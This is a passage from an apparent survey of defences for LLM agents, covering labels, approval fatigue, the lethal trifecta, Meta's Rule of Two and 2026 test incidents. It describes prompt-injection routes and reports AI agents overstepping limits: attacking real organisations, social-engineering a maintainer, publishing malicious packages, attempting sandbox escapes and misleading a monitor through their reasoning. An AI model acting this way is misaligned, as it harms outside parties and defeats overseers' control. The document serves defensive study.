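These options made a large difference on Bench-Corp, the researchers' own set of 20 office workflows. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of runs. It completed 56.5% without the temporary copies and 35.0% without the suggestions for clearing a refusal. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

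The new risk is that anything able to loosen a label can loosen the wrong one. For example, a function that removes account numbers from support tickets and labels the result public may miss a number that a customer has written out in words, so that number is labeled public too. An attacker may also try to trigger a release. Garby and colleagues' programming language guards against this by keeping an endorsed value untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement.

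*GIF* (2026) tests a language model as the declassifier. A model can recognize harmless uses of private data that a fixed rule would block, but security then depends on a model's judgment again. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their agent, Prudentia, because the decision to release private data depends so much on the situation. The user approves individual calls instead.

### Writing and maintaining the rules

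For each AgentDojo workplace, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had to assign every tool an action, a resource and a list of permitted purposes. They also had to mark the sensitive arguments and the output fields that an attacker could influence. After they fixed conflicting rules in a banking policy, their policy checker confirmed that all six intended workflows could finish, but a checker can't detect that a developer has trusted the wrong field.

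APPA lets operators spread out the work of labeling by adding labels gradually. It treats the result of an unlabeled tool as unknown and refuses a call only when a sensitive check depends on the missing label. Kravchenko and colleagues leave to future research how easily people can write APPA policies.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure them whenever the agent needs to do something new.

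Users who write their own rules often make them far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or Node, which is practically the same as allowing every command.

### Approval prompts

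Asking the user can allow a legitimate task that the software would otherwise refuse, but people who see too many prompts stop paying attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures and 97% in its August 2026 figures. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

An experiment described in the August 2026 article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

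Anthropic used this study to argue for its own product, a model that reviews commands in place of the user. The model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

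Even an attentive user may lack the information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without review, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show the code in that file.

Prompts about whole plans may work better than prompts about individual requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users probably rejected some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

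This weakens a common assumption in tests of label-based agents, including those by Kolluri and colleagues, that a user will review and stop any harmful call that needs approval. Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do so. It also strengthens the case for labels, because they can reduce the number of approval prompts. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked before every action with consequences needed 52.0 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed 41.3 and Prudentia 7.3. Prudentia also completed more tasks than the ordinary agent (80.0% against 72.3%).

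### Extra model calls, delay and money

The checks themselves cost almost nothing when ordinary software performs them. AgentCap's take less than 0.2 milliseconds. The expense comes from extra model calls and longer instructions. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost per AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, in US cents:

| Environment | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
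| Banking | 0.38 | 1.54 | 3.86 |
| Slack | 0.51 | 2.21 | 4.72 |
| Travel | 1.07 | 3.28 | 6.29 |
| Workspace | 1.04 | 1.67 | 3.92 |

FIDES cost 1.6 to 4.3 times as much as the ordinary agent, and Prudentia 3.8 to 10.3 times as much. Both make extra calls to a quarantined model, and Prudentia also uses turns for planning. With o4-mini, the average banking task took 2.6 turns with the ordinary agent, 3.4 with FIDES and 7.9 with Prudentia. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs. RTBAS and Twin Agent also make extra model calls, and each roughly doubled the cost in its own tests.

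Sparing someone an interruption is worth a few cents, at least on office tasks like these. The multiples matter more for an agent that runs for hours, and extra turns also mean longer waits.

### The designs side by side

The table gives utility without attacks and attack success, before and after each defense. It is not a ranking, because the models, attacks and tasks differ, and the AgentDojo rows without a version number may use different versions. The safest comparisons are AgentCap with Progent, and PACE with CaMeL on the same model, because in each pair one team ran both defenses on the same benchmark.

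| Design | Model | Benchmark | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | AgentDojo v1.2.2 | 81.4% to 78.4% | 45.6% to 5.1% |
| Progent (run by AgentCap's developers) | GPT-4o | AgentDojo v1.2.2 | 81.4% to 68.0% | 45.6% to about 5% |
| PACE | Qwen-3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 62.6% to 59.7% | 48.0% to 0% |
| CaMeL (run by PACE's developers) | Qwen-3.8-27B | AgentDojo | 62.6% to 35.1% | 48.0% to 0.3% |
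| PACE | gpt-5.6-luna | AgentDojo | 73.8% to 72.1% | 100% to 8.1% |
| CaMeL (run by PACE's developers) | gpt-5.6-luna | AgentDojo | 73.8% to 57.0% | 100% to 36.1% |
| SPA | gpt-5.4-nano | AgentDojo v1.2.2 | 53.0% to 29.0% | 0.4% to 0% |
| FIDES | GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 72.3% to 57.1% | Assumed to be 0% |
| Prudentia | GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 72.3% to 72.7% | Assumed to be 0% |
| APPA | Three 2026 models | Bench-Corp | 90.0–92.5% to 87–91% | 30.0–39.5% to 0% |
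| Flowsh | GPT-6.2 Sol | Terminal-Bench (utility only) | 77.9% to 61.8% | 51 of 51 to 0 of 40 |
| Restricted answers | GPT-5.2 | Bug fixing | 68.3% to 45.0% | 98.9% to 0% |
| Twin Agent | GPT-5.2 | Bug fixing | 61.2% to 62.5% | 97.0% to 0% |

The attack figures for PACE and CaMeL cover only the most successful group of attacks, so they look worse than averages across all attacks would. SPA's "before" figures already include the protection of a fixed plan. For FIDES and Prudentia, the first utility figure is for an agent that acts freely, and the second counts only tasks finished without asking the user anything.

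Results also depend heavily on who sets up the defense. When Li and colleagues ran FIDES on WASP, the most successful attacks worked between 23.8% and 40.5% of the time, and with one model FIDES completed none of the user's tasks. But Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom built FIDES, report that it performed about as well on WASP as Prudentia, which attackers never diverted.

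## Harm done with authority that was legitimately granted

A useful agent must be allowed to make some calls, and a misled or mistaken model can do harm with them even when the checks are strict and work as designed. The list of permitted calls is also a poor guide to how much harm is possible, because a call can have effects far beyond the tool that runs it.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions are the actions it may perform directly on the objects it can reach. Authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects that pass through other programs. For example, if Alice may read a password file and sends copies of the text to Bob, who may not, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. His authority depends on Alice's permissions to read the file and to talk to him, and on what she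 chooses to do.

Someone who knows only the permissions can still work out the most authority a program could have by assuming that every program passes on whatever it can. Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter limit. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and these limits. Miller and Shapiro add that it is unclear whether the principle of least privilege refers to permission or authority, and that the difference is enormous.

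It is especially large for AI agents, which spend much of their time sending text to people and other agents. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The team runs on seL4, a small operating system kernel that lets programs act only through capabilities. The agent that reads suppliers' emails has one tool, the inbox, so it can't pay anyone itself. But it reports to the agent that checks invoices, which reports to a coordinator, which gives work to the agents that approve and make payments. A supplier has no permissions in this system, but a persuasive email may give them some authority over the firm's bank account.

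### Putting a ceiling on the harm

Suppose an agent has permission to make three payments of at most 50 each, to payees on a list. However badly the model behaves, the most it can lose through those payments is

3 × 50 = 150.

If a grant allows *n* calls and each call can do at most *c* harm, the total harm can't exceed *n* × *c*. Software outside the model enforces both numbers, so the limit holds whether the harm comes from an attacker, a misunderstanding or a bug.

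Now suppose the agent may send one email to a customer, in its own words. Here *n* is 1, but nobody can say what *c* is. The email could reveal another customer's medical records or promise a refund that a court makes the company honor. The harm depends on what the customer does after reading it, which the grant can't restrict. Limiting the number of emails would reduce spam, but it wouldn't make the worst possible email less harmful.

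The figure of 150 covers only money sent through these payments, not other losses such as a penalty for a bill the agent failed to pay. It also applies to a single grant. If the system issues a new grant for each of 20 tasks a day, the daily ceiling is 3,000. Without a shared count, like the one AgentCap's delegation needs, two agents using the same permission could spend 300 between them.

A developer can sometimes narrow an open-ended permission. For example, the developer could let the agent fill in only the date in "Your order will arrive on ___", so that the worst it could do is give the wrong date. But the agent would then be little help to customers with unusual complaints.

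Budgets, expiry, revocation and reversible actions can all limit harm, in different ways.

A budget can cap the number of calls, total spending or computing time. In seL4, even processor time requires a capability. Alhindi gives each agent 20 milliseconds in every scheduling period and counts a tool's work against the time of the agent that called it. An agent that floods a tool with requests therefore uses up only its own time.

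*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes capabilities that expire after a set time, as AgentCap's tokens do. Expiry helps against permissions left over from an earlier task, but it doesn't limit what an agent does before the deadline, and software can make thousands of calls in a minute.

**Revocation.** In Alhindi's system, a supervising program can stop one agent while the others keep working. A person or program has to detect the problem first. The coordinator can send the supervisor a request to stop an agent, but the coordinator is also a language model and may have received the same misleading text.

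If an agent's actions are reversible and someone spots a mistake in time, the harm is limited to the work of undoing it. A bank could hold an agent's payments until the evening, and a coding agent's changes could stay in a temporary layer, as they do in Flowsh. This doesn't work for leaked secrets, because a disclosure can't be undone.

### Permitted calls with harmful content

The approval agent in Alhindi's accounts team has permission to approve invoices, so it can approve a false one. The kernel checks whether the agent may call the approval function but cannot verify that the invoice is genuine. The same problem arises when a planted instruction changes the body of an email in a fixed plan. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that credentials may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized there.

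Dividing a tool into smaller functions helps somewhat. Alhindi splits the bank tool into four, so one agent must approve a payment and another must make it. But if both agents rely on the same false invoice, they may make the same mistake. The split works better when one of the agents checks other evidence. In Alhindi's team, the invoice agent compares each invoice with the firm's own orders and receipts.

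Integrity labels can catch harmful content from an untrusted source, but not an error the model introduces itself. If the model reads only trusted documents and then enters a payment of 5,000 instead of 500, the wrong amount gets a trusted label. A payment ceiling below 5,000 would catch that error.

Alhindi's results roughly indicate how much harm remains. On AgentDojo, limiting the agents through seL4 reduced attack success from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. In a harsher test, where the attacker controlled the agent's code as well as the text it read, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. The other 27% presumably needed only permissions the agent properly held. That share could be higher in real use, because an attacker could choose goals that fit the agent's permissions, whereas many of AgentDojo's attacker goals have nothing to do with the user's task.

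### The lethal trifecta

Some calls do harm only in combination, which is why AgentCap lets a developer forbid certain pairs of permissions. The best-known rule of this kind comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can easily steal a user's data, he argues, if the agent has all of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
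- a way to communicate with the outside world

Willison's main example is GitHub's MCP server, which combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent using it could read public issues, which anyone can file, then read the user's private repositories and copy their contents into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). Programmers commonly want an agent to do each of these things. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether. He doesn't trust products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying. He adds that a vendor can fix its own product but can't protect people who combine tools from several vendors.

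*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, shows one difficulty in checking for the trifecta automatically. It lists ten forbidden combinations of permissions, and its version of the trifecta looks for access to credentials, permission to read files and permission to send data over the network. It leaves out exposure to untrusted content, because that depends on what the agent reads while it runs and isn't a fixed property of the package.

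*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* instead sets rules for which tool may run after which other tool. Such a rule can stop an agent from sending email after it reads customer records. But rules about pairs can block the full trifecta only by banning at least one pair of its parts, even when the third is absent.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta is only about stealing data, and an attacker may prefer to delete files or move money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

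- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

Meta applies this to an assistant that manages a user's email. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in an environment with no real data, such as a training environment. The developer could limit C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or by having the user check each draft. An agent may also change from one pair to another during a session. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems.

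Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice available and welcomed the addition of changing state. Posting in an online discussion as simonw (2025), he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. A co-author of the rule replied that removing B also means keeping the agent away from any system that matters, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

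Another participant in that discussion argued that much of what ordinary people want from agents requires all three properties. Developers would then have to rely on human approval, which leads to fatigue. Meta also expects some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, to be hard to fit within the rule.

The rule can also miss a danger spread across a team of agents. In Alhindi's accounts team, one agent reads email from outsiders, another sees the firm's private records, and a third moves money. No agent's own tools break the rule, but the team as a whole has all three properties. Alhindi's remedy is to analyze the whole team before it starts, using the same specification that the kernel enforces, and to trace how information could flow between agents. This is possible because the agents, tools and connections are fixed in advance. It would be much harder for a system that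 creates new agents as it works.

### When there is no attacker

Meta states that its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that reads only trusted data but can change production systems with little human involvement. This agent complies with the rule but could still delete a database by mistake.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* raises the possibility that a deceptive agent could also use properly granted permissions for a side task that nobody gave it. It suggests fixed prohibitions for the most serious cases, such as limiting internet access for agents that can reach a model's weights (the numbers that define the model).

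Many of the designs described earlier assume that the danger comes from outside text and that the model is otherwise trying to do what the user asked. This table shows how they fare when the model itself is the source of the problem:

| Mechanism | Protection when the model is at fault |
|---|---|
| Capabilities, sandboxes and budgets | Still limit which calls can succeed, and how many |
| Confidentiality labels | Still keep data from people who aren't allowed to read it, unless the policy makes exceptions |
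| Integrity labels and provenance checks | Little, since everything the model read may be trusted |
| Fixed plans | Prevent later departures from the plan, but the model may have written a harmful plan |
| Privileged and quarantined models | Little, since the privileged model holds the tools |
| Permissions written by a second model | Some, if the second model understood the task and isn't at fault too |

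In systems with confidentiality labels, robust declassification lets private data go to a new recipient from a trusted context. This is sensible if such a context means that the user wanted the data sent, but a model with an aim of its own could use it to send a secret to anyone. A developer worried about this would have to require permission for every recipient, which would also block some sharing the user intended.

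### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Two sets of incidents from 2026 show what agents may do with broad access when nobody is attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one set in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

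Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

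The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and they were trying to complete the task AISI had set. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had explicitly told them to avoid social engineering or restrict their use of the internet.

These events began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic three days later, on July 28, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

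### Anthropic's review

The AISI report followed a disclosure by Anthropic, which had searched about 141,000 of its test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, and all four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

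In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. It was available for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realized the system was real.

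Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But Anthropic (2026) later found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued a narrow task. It found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercise.

AISI meant to give its agents internet access, while Anthropic did not, so only AISI's case is strictly about authority that someone intended to grant. In both cases, however, the agents could contact almost any computer on the internet just by naming it, which is a very broad form of ambient authority.

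### What narrower grants would have prevented

AISI's agents needed to download tools, which they could have done from a server that held approved software and accepted no uploads. They would then have been unable to post code, create accounts or message strangers, whatever they decided to do. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these exercises, as it had already done in its other tests, and will require a justification for internet access.

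Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model, and keep the access keys for that connection outside the agent's environment. Partners must check this configuration before each evaluation and state in every prompt what is in scope.

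A capability could also have prevented the confusion over the company's name. Opus 4.7 treated the real company as part of the exercise because it had the right name and the model could reach it. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes more generally that being able to reach a system doesn't make it an authorized target. If the test software had given the agent an open connection to one machine and no way to open others, the agent would not have had to identify its target by name, just as Hardy's repaired compiler had no file name to misuse.

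The Rule of Two would have been less help to AISI. Its agents could read untrusted text and act on the internet, but they had no access to AISI's other systems. On a literal reading, they had only properties A and C, which the rule allows. The rule is meant to protect an agent's user from prompt injection, so it doesn't cover everyone an agent might harm, such as the outsiders these agents targeted.

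Narrow grants also depend on the software that enforces them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in its package download service, which was meant to be their only connection to the outside. AISI's approved software server would be exposed to the same kind of attack. Alhindi sees this as a reason to enforce limits with a kernel small enough to verify. But the proofs about seL4 apply only to particular configurations and don't cover the programs that provide the tools.

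### Is limiting what an agent can reach enough?

AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries. Anthropic's follow-up tests support this. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the test was designed to provoke bad behavior and the models correctly believed they were in a simulation. Even so, a system that relies on the model's restraint would need much lower rates.

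Adding a second model as a monitor doesn't fully solve the problem. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A limit on network access would have applied regardless of the model's reasoning.

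The case for relying partly on the model's judgment is that useful permissions are often broad. An accounts agent must be able to approve invoices, some of which will be false. AISI wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with internet access, which it couldn't do in a completely sealed test. Anthropic accepts that isolation would have prevented its incidents but argues that a model should still behave well when other protections fail.

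Models' judgment can also improve. In sandbox tests, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized. The research model that stopped on its own is weaker evidence, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

The incidents support limiting agents to the access their tasks need. AISI's agents didn't need to contact strangers, and Anthropic's didn't need the internet. The incidents are less informative about an agent that must write freely to customers, because it couldn't do its job without that permission. A company that can afford to lose 150 can let the agent make its three payments unattended, but if the agent writes to customers, the company has to trust the model or have someone read the emails first.
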